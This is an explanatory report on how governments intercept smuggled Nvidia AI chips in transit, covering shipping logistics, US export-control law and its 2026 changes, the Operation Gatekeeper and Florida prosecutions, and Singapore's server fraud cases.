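# Interdiction and Seizure of Smuggled AI Chips in Transit

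## How AI chips travel, and who may stop them

AI chips are processors built for training and running AI models. The leading supplier is Nvidia, an American company, whose H100, H200 and B200 chips appear most often in smuggling cases. The United States restricts the sale of these chips to China, and smugglers evade the restriction mostly through diversion, in which the paperwork names a buyer in a permitted country but the chips go to someone else. Diversion often involves re-export, in which the chips are shipped from the country that first received them to another country.

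Governments occasionally stop a shipment before it reaches a forbidden buyer. This is called interdiction, and it includes inspecting goods, turning them back or diverting them, boarding ships or aircraft, and seizing cargo. States have long used it against weapons programmes. The US-led Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI), set up in 2003, aims to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction and their parts. The same tools would matter for AI if governments ever agreed on a compute cap, a limit on the computing power anyone may hold or use to train AI, because they would have to stop chips from moving outside the agreement. How well interdiction could do that would depend first on how chips are shipped and who has legal power over them at each place they pass through.

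### What is in the crate

A bare chip rarely travels by itself. It sits on a module with its memory, and eight modules go onto a baseboard. A baseboard with eight B200s weighs 32 kg, according to NVIDIA's *HGX B200 PCF Summary*, a carbon-footprint sheet. Adding central processors, network cards, fans and power supplies makes a server. NVIDIA lists its own eight-chip server, the DGX B200, at up to 142.4 kg, a little under half a metre high and 90 cm deep. It lists the newer DGX B300 at 207.6 kg packed, in a box of roughly 1.2 by 0.7 by 1.1 metres that two people can move with a pallet jack. The largest unit is a full rack, the GB200 NVL72, which holds 72 chips and weighs 1.36 tonnes, according to TechRadar's *This is what Nvidia's exaflop supercomputer in a rack looks like*.

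Prices are less certain than weights. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GB200 Superchip costs up to $70,000* reported $30,000 to $40,000 for a B200 and about $3 million for the rack. It attributed the B200 range to Nvidia's chief executive at the launch. Dividing these prices by the weights gives a rough value per kilogram.

| Item | Weight | Value at launch prices | Value per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseboard with eight B200s | 32 kg | $240,000–320,000 (chips only) | $7,500–10,000 |
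| DGX B200 server | 142.4 kg | $240,000–320,000 (chips only) | $1,700–2,250 |
| GB200 NVL72 rack | 1,360 kg | about $3 million | about $2,200 |

AI chips are worth so much per kilogram that smugglers probably send most of them by air. If an airline charges $10 a kilogram, flying a packed server of about 208 kg costs some $2,100, which is less than 1% of the value of its chips. Sea freight is cheaper per kilogram but slow. At 10% interest a year, $300,000 of hardware costs $2,500 in interest for each month at sea, in addition to the value of the computing it could have done. This conclusion is inferred from weight and price rather than a count of shipments, and full racks are the likeliest exception. If it is right, officials would meet most of the traffic at airports and the warehouses around them, and would have hours to act rather than the weeks a ship would give them.

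### One lawful order and its papers

An order of 50 eight-chip B200 servers for a data-centre company in Thailand would contain 400 chips, worth $12–16 million at launch prices, and would weigh about ten tonnes once packed.

Nvidia designs the chips and a contract manufacturer makes them. For the H200, that manufacturer is the Taiwanese firm TSMC. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some buy from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, and others buy through distributors and resellers. Only a few distributors are large, among them TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, and they seldom sell to the final customer. They supply resellers, which are numerous, mostly small and spread around the world. The Thai company buys from one of these resellers.

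The purchase order is a private document between buyer and seller. The end-user statement matters more for export control. In it, the buyer declares who will use the servers and what for, and the exporter keeps it on file. If the sale needs a licence, the statement also goes to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs and enforces export controls. The seller then draws up a commercial invoice listing the price, quantity and parties. Customs officers at both ends of the journey will want this invoice.

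If servers are being exported from California, the exporter or its freight forwarder, the firm that arranges the transport, must first file the shipment's details with the US government through the Automated Export System, which returns a transaction number as proof. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS, the Census Bureau and Customs and Border Protection can see these filings, but the public cannot. Census Bureau rules require the filing 24 hours before loading for goods sent by ship, but only two hours before scheduled departure for goods sent by air.

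The airline or forwarder issues an air waybill (the equivalent at sea is a bill of lading), which describes the contents and names the sender and the consignee, the party due to receive them. The carrier, the forwarder and customs see it, and the carrier's tracking system records where each package has been. When the shipment arrives, Thai customs takes an import declaration. The warehouse then writes a receiving report, and the data centre enters the serial numbers in its inventory. These last two records normally stay inside the company.

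Nobody in this chain routinely sees all the papers. The American filing covers only the leg out of the United States, so if the same crates leave Bangkok a week later for another country, no new entry appears in the Automated Export System. Papers can also be false. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of document checks as low because forgery is easy and shell companies can hide the real buyer. They consider the checks useful mainly against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication.

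Technical tracking does not fill the gap. The most promising method Avellar and Grunewald discuss measures how long a chip takes to respond to trusted servers at known locations, and uses the delay to calculate how far away the chip can be. A boxed chip does not respond, so the method gives little information about goods during shipping and warehousing, when an interdiction would have to happen. After delivery, officials can make an end-use check, a visit to confirm that the goods are at the declared location and with the declared user. They need a list to check against, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that the general US record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. The exception they name was a class of pre-approved foreign data centres, which had to keep such logs and report twice a year. BIS abolished that class in November 2026.

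### Who has power over the crate

The exporting state is in the best position to stop a shipment while the goods are on its soil. Its officers can open the crate, and the exporter is usually within reach of its courts.

In the United States, several statutes allow officers to stop outbound goods. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the legal basis for the chip rules, authorizes Commerce Department officers to inspect, search, detain and seize controlled items (50 U.S.C. 4820). An older law, 22 U.S.C. 401, originally dealt with arms but also covers "other articles". It lets customs officers seize goods, and the vehicle or aircraft carrying them, when the officers have probable cause to believe that someone is exporting the goods illegally. Under 19 U.S.C. 1595a(d), merchandise that anyone illegally exports or tries to export is subject to seizure and forfeiture.

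Detention, seizure and forfeiture are different, though news reports tend to mix them up. Officials detain a shipment when they hold it for checks, and they may well release it the next day. In a seizure, the government takes the goods into custody under legal authority, but the owner still owns them and can contest the seizure. Forfeiture ends that ownership, through either an uncontested administrative notice or a court order. Under US customs statutes, administrative forfeiture is generally limited to goods worth $500,000 or less, so forfeiting a consignment of three or more B200 servers would require a court order.

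All of this applies only if the goods pass through the United States, and many do not. TSMC makes H200s in Taiwan, and a builder can assemble servers in Asia and sell them there. US law still applies to these goods under the foreign direct product rule, which covers chips that foreign factories make with American technology. National Law Review (2026) notes that such a chip stays subject to US export controls after someone builds it into a foreign-made server. Avellar and Grunewald quote the government's phrase for this principle, "the law follows the goods". But a US customs inspector has no power to open a crate at an airport in Taipei or Bangkok, so the US government has to ask the local authorities.

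A transit state is a country through which goods pass on their way elsewhere. It has full authority over cargo on its territory, including cargo in free trade zones. These are areas, often at ports or airports, where traders can store goods and send them on with lighter customs formalities because the goods are not entering the local market. The state's police and customs officers can enter these zones.

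A transit state often has no grounds in its own law to stop smuggled chips. Breaching American export rules is not by itself an offence in Singapore or Malaysia, so officers there need a violation of local law, such as a false customs declaration, fraud, or sending on strategic goods without a required permit. Without a tip, they are also unlikely to spot a smuggled server with clean papers, because it looks like any other. World trade rules add some pressure to let cargo through, because they protect freedom of transit, with exceptions for customs enforcement and security. A government may also hesitate to hold up freight at a hub whose business depends on moving it quickly.

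On the high seas, authority over a ship shifts to its flag state, the country where it is registered, and other states normally need that country's consent to board. This matters less for air cargo, because a plane has to land and comes under local law when it does.

The destination state can refuse entry. In chip smuggling that state is China, which has used this power on a large scale in 2026 against chips that Washington had licensed, even though Chinese firms want them.

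### The US rules at the end of 2026

The first controls on advanced chips came out on 7 October 2022, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which tightened them a year later. For some time, the policy on exporting the H200 to China was a presumption of denial, meaning that exporters could apply for a licence but should expect to be refused.

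In December 2025 President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made this a rule on 15 January. BIS now reviews each application on its merits if the chip falls under set limits on performance and memory speed. An independent laboratory in the United States must test each shipment, though it may test only a sample, and sales of a product to China may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American customers. The new policy covers only exports from the United States, and re-exports from a third country still face a presumption of denial. Two identical H200s may therefore arrive in Shenzhen, one lawfully from California and one unlawfully from Singapore, and an officer could tell them apart only by their papers.

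By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved more than 800,000 advanced chips from Nvidia and its rival AMD for Chinese companies, out of over 3.4 million applied for, according to Vedomosti's *Nvidia планировала продать чипы связанной с Megaspeed фирме*, which cites a New York Times report on documents released by members of a congressional committee. Beijing then restricted H200 imports to favour domestic chips, and in November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to a Reuters report cited in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them in the quarter to 25 October. Spread over 600,000 chips, $2.4 billion comes to $4,000 each, far too little for an H200,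 so either most of the stock belongs to other quarters or the count is too high. The US never approved sales of the more powerful Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

The other large change is an interim final rule, which applies at once while the agency still takes comments. It took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters already needed licences to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, by the count in Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated. The rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because BIS considers chips sent there more likely than normal to be diverted. BIS decides case by case, and its criteria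 include how well each country enforces its own export controls. Exporters need no licence to send chips to a buyer whose ultimate parent company is American, but they must then report every month what they sent and to whom.

For interdiction, this means the offence occurs earlier. Until November, the order from Thailand would in practice have needed no licence, so an officer in California could hold it only with grounds to think that the declared buyer was a front. Now the officer can hold it if the licence is missing, unless the exporter claims the exemption for American companies, and can check for the licence before the plane leaves. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that goods already in transit could proceed under the old terms if they arrived within 30 days. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that BIS has also threatened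 countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and stricter licensing. These threats give transit states a reason to act that their own laws may not provide.

The rule's other half covers chips that never go to China. A Chinese company can rent computing power in a Malaysian or Norwegian data centre and use it over the internet. Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country.

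TPP measures a chip's speed. It is the number of arithmetic operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The limit of 12 million TPP is therefore about 750 H100s, the figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch. (The size of a training run is instead measured by the total number of operations used, in FLOP.) A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, or 2.3 H100-equivalents, meaning it has the computing power of 2.3 H100s. About 42 servers with eight B200s each would reach the limit, and together they weigh about six tonnes without packaging. The Thai order of 50 servers would exceed it if the company rented all of them to a Chinese customer.

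Splitting the servers between sites does not avoid the licence requirement if a network joins them into one pool. The requirement also covers later changes of use, so a data centre that takes on a large Chinese customer next year would need a licence for servers it already has. BIS's authority to do this is open to dispute. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier advised that a company selling computing capacity is not exporting anything, and that BIS had pressed Congress for a new statute on remote access. In any case, customs officers can do nothing about rented computing power, because the servers arrive lawfully at the address on the waybill and stay there.

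### Before delivery and after

Once chips have reached a forbidden buyer, the remaining option is to punish the people who sent them, and the United States has ample law for that. Under the Export Control Reform Act, a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, and foreign resellers are liable along with American ones. BIS can fine them on its own authority, but the Justice Department can jail them only with an indictment and, if they are abroad, an arrest and usually an extradition. Nvidia and the server builders usually avoid liability because, as Avellar and Grunewald explain, they are responsible for what a reseller does later only if they had "knowledge", which includes ignoring plain warning signs.

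Seizing smuggled AI chips in transit keeps them from the buyer, even if nobody goes to prison. A prosecution after delivery may deter other smugglers, and a court can order forfeiture of the profits, but by then the chips are running in a data centre outside the court's reach. Press releases about smuggling cases often give one dollar figure for everything a group is accused of shipping. That figure can include both servers seized at a loading dock and servers delivered months before the investigation began. Only the seized servers count towards an interception rate, which is the share of smuggled goods that officials seize before delivery.

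## Seizures before export: Operation Gatekeeper and the Florida case

In late 2025 the US Justice Department announced two cases in which federal agents stopped AI chips on their way to China. The larger one, Operation Gatekeeper, involves the Houston company Hao Global and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu. The other involves Janford Realtor, a Tampa, Florida, company that authorities say never took part in a property deal. In both cases some chips got through before agents caught later shipments.

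According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025. Prosecutors have also charged Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, who have pleaded not guilty. No court has decided the allegations against them.

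### Hao Global's orders

Citing the plea agreement, The Wire China reported that Hsu initially agreed to buy more than 7,000 chips from the computer maker Lenovo for about $160 million. That total therefore seems to cover what Hsu planned to buy, which may be much more than he shipped. The two orders that The Wire China describes in detail come to $66.4 million and about 2,900 chips. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a BIS agent's sworn statement against Yuan, gives a similar figure of at least $60 million for purchases by a Houston company whose description matches Hao Global.

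The first order, in October 2024, was for 60 H100 baseboards at $10.8 million. Hsu told Lenovo the chips were for a user in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. In November a courier collected the baseboards in North Carolina, took them to New York and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong without being stopped. The Wire China found no indication in the court papers that Lenovo took part in the scheme, and Lenovo says the customer falsified its identity and paperwork.

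The second buyer was Fortune Global, a logistics company in Hong Kong. It wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same sum as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 baseboards. This time he named an AI company in Thailand as the user. The first 32 baseboards reached Atlanta, where BIS agents detained them in February. At the order's average price of about $185,000 each, they were worth about $5.9 million.

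CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* reports that the Atlanta shipment had "incorrect and misclassified shipping information". Neither CyberScoop nor The Wire China mentions an informant, so this may be the only stop in the case that was prompted by paperwork errors. Agents may also have been watching Hsu already and noticed the errors afterwards.

Hsu stayed in business after the loss. According to Fox, the Houston company arranged on 14 March to collect more chips from the same supplier, and they arrived at a New York warehouse the next day. From then on, the chips went through a group of warehouses around New York, where workers disguised them before export.

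CyberScoop writes that Hsu's group loaded goods onto boats, but the routes Fox and The Wire China describe mostly involve aircraft or air freight depots. This fits the earlier inference that smugglers prefer to fly chips.

### The New Jersey warehouse

A US logistics company stored and repacked the chips for a client in China. The client's orders listed the number, weight and size of the pallets but not their contents. On 10 May 2025, BIS agents interviewed a representative of the company and learned that 14 pallets were in its New Jersey warehouse and another 26 were on the way.

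According to The Wire China, it is not clear who tipped off the agents. However, Fox and O'Neill (2025), in *Criminal Complaint*, the corresponding statement against Gong, both say that agents received the information on the date of that interview. The representative is therefore the most likely source, although neither agent says who approached whom.

Two days later an undercover agent spent about an hour in the warehouse and watched two workers cover Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. One worker said the new labels were for "export purposes". O'Neill alleges that Gong hired the workers and instructed them in a group chat. On 13 May agents moved all the chips to a government-controlled warehouse.

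The owners thought that the undercover agent had stolen the goods. Someone acting for the owners offered him $1 million to return them if inspectors could check them first. Fox alleges that Yuan, who ran a Virginia IT company with a parent in Beijing, organised the inspectors, at least four of whom worked for his company. On 27 May the inspectors opened every box while agents watched, and the $1 million arrived in a bank account that the government had set up. When three trucks came for the goods the next morning, BIS openly detained the goods.

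Fox lists what BIS held:

- 91 baseboards with eight H200s each
- 20 baseboards with eight A100s each (the A100 is the generation before the H100)
- 25 servers fitted with A100 baseboards
- 6 other servers
- 14 boxes of ten H200s
- 23 Nvidia baseboards that agents could not identify because of the altered labels.

He values it all at about $30.3 million. The inspectors had brought their own inventory, which uses different descriptions but also lists 179 items, so agents seem to have caught the whole consignment. The identified baseboards and the boxes account for 1,028 chips. If the servers and the unidentified baseboards held eight chips each, the total would be about 1,460.

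Holding the goods also produced evidence. On 3 June, BIS sent a detention notice to a lawyer who said he represented the owner, and someone then had to explain who had bought the chips and why. Fox quotes messages in which Yuan's colleagues discussed presenting his company as the buyer because they worried that another company in the chain was a shell that "cannot stand up to in-depth scrutiny by BIS". Fox alleges that Yuan helped direct these discussions, but he also quotes Yuan warning that manipulating the documents would be obvious. If agents had let the pallets leave and investigated later, the owners would have had no reason for these conversations.

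On 28 May an employee cooperating with the investigation told agents about a separate batch of 85 A100s in the Virginia offices of Yuan's company and sent photographs of the boxes. A carrier collected the chips on 2 June, and agents found them the next day in another New Jersey warehouse, with false labels and papers for a buyer in Germany. After the agents' visit the papers changed to show a flight from Newark to Taipei on 8 June, but the agents were following the pallet itself and did not lose track of it. BIS told the freight forwarder on 6 June that it was detaining the shipment. Agents opened all 26 boxes four days later and found $663,000 worth of chips.

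### What the $50 million covers

Accounts of the case include two different sums of about $50 million. Hsu and Hao Global received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China. The government also seized about $50 million in assets, but official descriptions of those assets disagree. The Justice Department's headline describes them as "advanced GPUs", but the text below says that the United States seized over $50 million "in Nvidia technologies and cash". The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas' *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* repeats the headline figure and does not mention cash. Axios' *DOJ* (2025) also reported $50 million of GPUs.

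The department's text is the best guide because it is the only description here that separates hardware from cash, and Fox confirms that the government received at least $1 million in cash. The $50 million therefore includes both chips and cash. The stops described in the court papers and press reports total less than that.

| Date and place | What the government held | Value | How agents found it |
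|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025, Atlanta | 32 baseboards | about $5.9 million (estimate) | Not known; the shipping information was wrong |
| 13 May 2025, New Jersey | 179 items, including 91 H200 baseboards | about $30.3 million | Interview with the logistics company |
| 27 May 2025, Houston bank account | Payment for the return of the chips | $1 million | Undercover agent |
| 6 June 2025, before a flight from Newark | 85 A100s | $663,000 | Cooperating employee |

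These come to about $38 million, including about $37 million of hardware. The other $12 million or more could come from more chips, money from Hsu's accounts, or a higher valuation of the same goods. Agents stopped at least $31 million of hardware, the amount Fox itemises, and probably about $37 million.

Fox and O'Neill consistently write that BIS "detained" the chips, while the department used the word "seized" in its announcement six months later. The government may have formally seized them in between, or the department may have used the word loosely. Either way, the chips stayed in the United States, so they count as intercepted. Neither agent discusses forfeiture, which determines whether the owners have permanently lost the chips.

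The $50 million and $160 million figures cover different goods, so their ratio, 31%, is not the share of the traffic that agents caught. The $160 million figure is for Hsu's scheme. The New Jersey warehouse also held goods from a Massachusetts retailer, and the owners wrote in their notes that 100 of the H200s belonged to someone else.

It is also unclear how much got out. After the tip, agents searched the Automated Export System and found that a New York shipping company had been using the same false descriptions since 12 March to declare exports to an air freight depot near Toronto. Shipping papers from mid-March show 23 similarly described items going to the Hong Kong logistics company, and agents believe these were Nvidia chips. O'Neill says that on 29 April the workers reported relabelling 60 units in one day, apparently baseboards. Neither agent says where those went. At Hao Global's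 prices, 60 baseboards would be worth about $11 million, nearly twice as much as the Atlanta shipment.

Hsu faces up to 10 years in prison for smuggling and five for the export violations, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. He has agreed to cooperate, which could shorten his sentence. The court had set sentencing for 18 February 2026, but The Wire China reported no sentence when it described the case on 1 March. Gong and Yuan were then awaiting a jury trial in Houston. Gong faces up to 10 years if convicted of conspiring to smuggle goods, and Yuan up to 20 for conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act.

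The department announced the case on the same day in December 2025 that President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to China. Most of the chips agents identified in New Jersey were H200s, so within weeks an exporter could have applied for a licence to send the same model there. CyberScoop quotes Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, who argues that prosecutors should still pursue smugglers because nobody knows who uses chips sold on a black market.

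### The Florida case

In November 2025, federal agents arrested Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond, Cham Li and Jing Chen over exports by Janford Realtor. *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* (Gerut, 2025) summarises the indictment. Prosecutors allege that Ho and Li controlled Janford, that they and Chen found customers in China, and that Raymond supplied chips through his electronics company in Alabama. The chips allegedly travelled through Malaysia and Thailand.

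According to the indictment, the group sent 400 A100s to China in two shipments that arrived between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement disrupted the third and fourth shipments, which contained ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) supercomputers with H100s and 50 separate H200s. Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* lists the 50 H200s among the chips that reached China. Gerut's account is probably right, because it separates the completed shipments from the disrupted ones.

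Gerut does not say what "disrupted" means in this case. Agents may have seized the machines at a warehouse or airport, or persuaded a supplier to cancel the sale. The case is therefore weaker evidence about seizure than Operation Gatekeeper, for which Fox lists the goods the government holds.

Gerut also doesn't explain why the third shipment failed after the second succeeded. The known difference is the hardware, which changed from A100s to newer, more expensive chips. A supplier might have looked more closely at an order for ten supercomputers, or the first two shipments might have left enough export filings and bank transfers for investigators to find the group. A tip from an informant is also plausible, since informants led agents to two of the three hardware shipments in Operation Gatekeeper, but that isn't evidence about the Florida case.

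Assuming each supercomputer held eight H100s, agents stopped about a quarter of the chips in the Florida case (130 of 530), but about half of the computing power, which is what a compute cap would limit. An A100 has a little under a third of the computing power of an H100, so the 400 A100s that arrived were equivalent to about 126 H100s. An H200 does about as many operations per second as an H100, so the disrupted chips were equivalent to about 130 H100s.

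All four men face charges of export violations, smuggling and money laundering. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two of the eleven people charged in four federal chip cases, including this one, had pleaded guilty by the end of November 2026. That count does not show whether either of the two was a Florida defendant.

### Knowing which crate to open

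Operation Gatekeeper shows the exporting state's advantages. BIS agents could enter the New Jersey warehouse three days after learning about the pallets and take the contents. They could hold the goods for weeks while an undercover agent negotiated with the owners, and interview the warehouse operator, the shipping company's staff and one of the workers. Yuan and Gong were in the country, so agents could arrest them without extradition.

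The United States also had the export filings, but these became much more useful after the tip. The false declarations had been in the system for two months, and the Canadian shipments had gone ahead. An officer with no other information would have seen only descriptions of ordinary computer parts that needed no licence. Once agents knew what the false descriptions meant, they could search for the same words and trace earlier exports.

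The licence rules of November 2026 would help with some of these shipments. Hsu claimed that the Atlanta consignment was for a company in Thailand, and an exporter would now normally need a licence to send H100s or H200s there. The rules would help much less with chips declared as something else, because an officer would have no reason to ask for a licence.

Opening crates at random is slow. Checking the New Jersey consignment, which filled dozens of pallets, took a team of inspectors with photographs and an inventory. At an airport, the two-hour filing deadline leaves little time for a search like that. Neither Fox nor O'Neill says what share of outbound cargo US officers open, and without that figure nobody can calculate the chance that a routine inspection would have found these chips.

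BIS has few resources for the work. A single shipment of high-end chips can cost more than the agency's annual enforcement budget, according to Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, whom CyberScoop cites. The Wire China reports that staff have been leaving BIS steadily since the start of 2025.

Location trackers can help once agents suspect a shipment. According to press reports in August 2025, US authorities had placed them in some server shipments. Unlike the response-time method described earlier, a tracker with its own battery works while the chips are boxed. It can show that a crate declared for Malaysia has gone on to Hong Kong, even if the paperwork has changed. Agents can then ask a transit state to stop the crate before it leaves, or use the route to identify other people in the network.

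Letting a shipment travel so that agents can follow it is risky. If it reaches China before anyone acts, the buyer has the chips, although the tracker has provided evidence for a prosecution. Smugglers may also find the tracker. The workers in New Jersey opened the boxes and handled each baseboard, so they might well have noticed one in the packaging. Fox writes that agents "tracked" the 85 A100s from Virginia to New Jersey but mentions no device, and the cooperating employee had sent the agents a photograph of the shipping document.

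Agents also need a reason to suspect a shipment before they put a tracker in it. In New Jersey and Virginia, that reason came from people who handled the goods. Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the study of chip-export verification discussed earlier, told The Wire China that someone had reported the scheme "out of the goodness of their heart". He pointed to a bill in Congress that would encourage such reports, and said BIS would ideally be able to pay informants a share of the penalties.

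## Singapore: fraud charges and the Megaspeed investigation

US agents could hold the New Jersey chips because exporting them without a licence would have broken American law. Singapore's police do not enforce that law and have instead charged people with lying to the companies that sold them servers. The servers had already gone to Malaysia by the time a minister explained the case in public.

### What Singapore's law covers

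Tan See Leng, then Second Minister for Trade and Industry, told Parliament on 18 February 2025 that Singapore has no legal obligation to enforce another country's unilateral export controls. CNA's *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties* explains that Singapore's own export control law, the Strategic Goods (Control) Act, follows multilateral agreements and UN Security Council measures. The US chip rules are not among these. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong repeated the position on 24 November 2026: "We do not enforce America's export controls". He added that Singapore did not want companies to use the country to evade them, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*.

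Lying about the servers can still be a crime in Singapore. Fraud by false representation, under section 424B of the Penal Code, carries up to 20 years in prison. Home affairs minister K Shanmugam said in March 2025 that false statements made in Singapore about where servers will end up are an offence under Singapore law, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025). A buyer could make such a statement to a supplier to get the servers, or to Singapore's agencies in customs documents. Customs officers opened a separate inquiry under the Customs Act and the Regulation of Imports and Exports Act. The charges police have described since then come under other laws, and the fraud charges all concern statements to suppliers.

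This offence does not depend on US law. Prosecutors have to show that the buyer dishonestly misrepresented who would use the servers, but not that the servers contained controlled chips or reached China. Wiki.sg's *Aperia Group Nvidia chips fraud case* notes that the authorities have not accused the defendants of breaching US export controls.

Fraud law can also apply to servers that never enter Singapore. Nvidia billed about 22% of its quarterly revenue to customers there, but Tan told Parliament that products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1% of the company's revenue. He explained that international companies often handle billing for several countries from one office. If a server goes straight from a factory in Taiwan to Malaysia, Singapore's customs officers cannot inspect it, but someone in Singapore may still have signed a false end-user statement to buy it.

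The servers in the cases that police are investigating did pass through Singapore. They continued to Malaysia without entering the local market, according to a Home Affairs Ministry statement in The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026). Tan's figure covered products that Nvidia sold, so it may leave out servers from builders such as Dell and Super Micro that passed through Singapore in this way.

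### The server fraud cases

The investigation began with an anonymous tip. Press reports connect it to a US inquiry into whether DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had obtained restricted chips through other countries. But Shanmugam said that the tip did not come from any government and that Singapore had investigated independently.

On 26 February 2025, police and customs officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). They took documents and electronic records. The Sun's *Singapore adds charges for two held in server fraud case* reports that the police had 42 devices to examine, including phones and laptops. Prosecutors charged three men on 27 February, and by November 2026 they had charged five people and six companies.

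| Defendant | Role | Charges | First charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Wei | Chief executive, Aperia Group | 8 of fraud, 3 of money laundering | February 2025 |
| Aaron Woon | Head of sales, Aperia Group | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering | February 2025 |
| Jenny Lim | Chief financial officer, Aperia Group | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering | April 2026 |
| Three Aperia companies | Alleged false end users | 8 of fraud in total | July 2026 |
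| Li Ming | Alleged controller of Luxuriate Your Life | 2 of fraud, 3 others | February 2025 |
| Luxuriate Your Life | Server buyer | 2 of fraud | July 2026 |
| Shi Bingzhe | Officer of Superphi and NJ Global Financial | 41 of money laundering | November 2026 |
| Superphi and NJ Global Financial | Bought servers from Aperia International | 41 of money laundering in total | November 2026 |

Most of the charges concern Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in Southeast Asia. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026), prosecutors allege that between November 2023 and February 2025, Wei, Woon and Lim told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers it was buying. They allegedly did this on an end-user certification form. Charge sheets quoted by ThePrint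 describe a false promise that the servers "would not be transferred to a person other than the authorised ultimate consignee".

The allegations against Li involve a different company and only one supplier. Police say he twice misled Super Micro in November 2023 by claiming that he was an employee of Luxuriate Your Life and that the company would keep the servers and lease them out.

The November 2026 charges concern 917 of Aperia International's servers, which it allegedly sold to Superphi and NJ Global Financial in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, according to the police account reported in EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026). The transactions averaged about 22 servers each and took place roughly once a week. Police allege that the two companies had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers were the proceeds of Aperia's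 fraud.

The 917 servers were worth more than $100 million, according to CNA reporting cited in Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*. If the total was close to $100 million, the average server cost about $109,000. Hao Global paid about $180,000 for a baseboard with eight H100s, without the rest of the server. Some of the 917 servers therefore probably had fewer or older chips, or no AI chips at all. This is consistent with the government's statement that the servers "may" have contained Nvidia chips.

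Police announced in July that they had seized or frozen more than S$56 million in assets. Nearly all of this is a house valued at S$55 million, which a police order bars its owner from selling. Prosecutors allege that Wei paid for it partly with about S$38 million (US$29 million) in criminal proceeds. The remaining S$1 million or so was in bank accounts. Police listed no servers among the assets.

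Wei denies all 11 charges, which his lawyer called "misconceived", according to CNA's *Tech firm CEO charged with laundering S$38 million in bungalow purchase*. The Aperia companies also deny wrongdoing. Their spokesperson asked the authorities to consider "regulatory flux" and said the deals had required compliance with the rules of several countries. That argument would be stronger against a charge of breaking export rules, which changed several times in this period, than against one of lying about who would use the servers.

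The court adjourned the Aperia cases for pre-trial conferences in July. Shi and his two companies are due back in court on 4 January 2027, according to Infobae's *Singapur acusa a un quinto implicado en el caso de los servidores* (2026). His lawyer has said he is cooperating with the investigation.

None of these charges depends on where the servers are now. Shanmugam said in March 2025 that they had gone to Malaysia and that Singapore did not know whether they had stayed there. "We have no visibility beyond our borders," he said, and asked Malaysia and the United States for information.

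### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that buys Nvidia servers, installs them in data centres elsewhere in Southeast Asia and rents them out. Its customers have included the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Renting computing power to Chinese companies this way was generally legal before the US rule of November 2026. Investigators are examining whether some of the servers also went to China.

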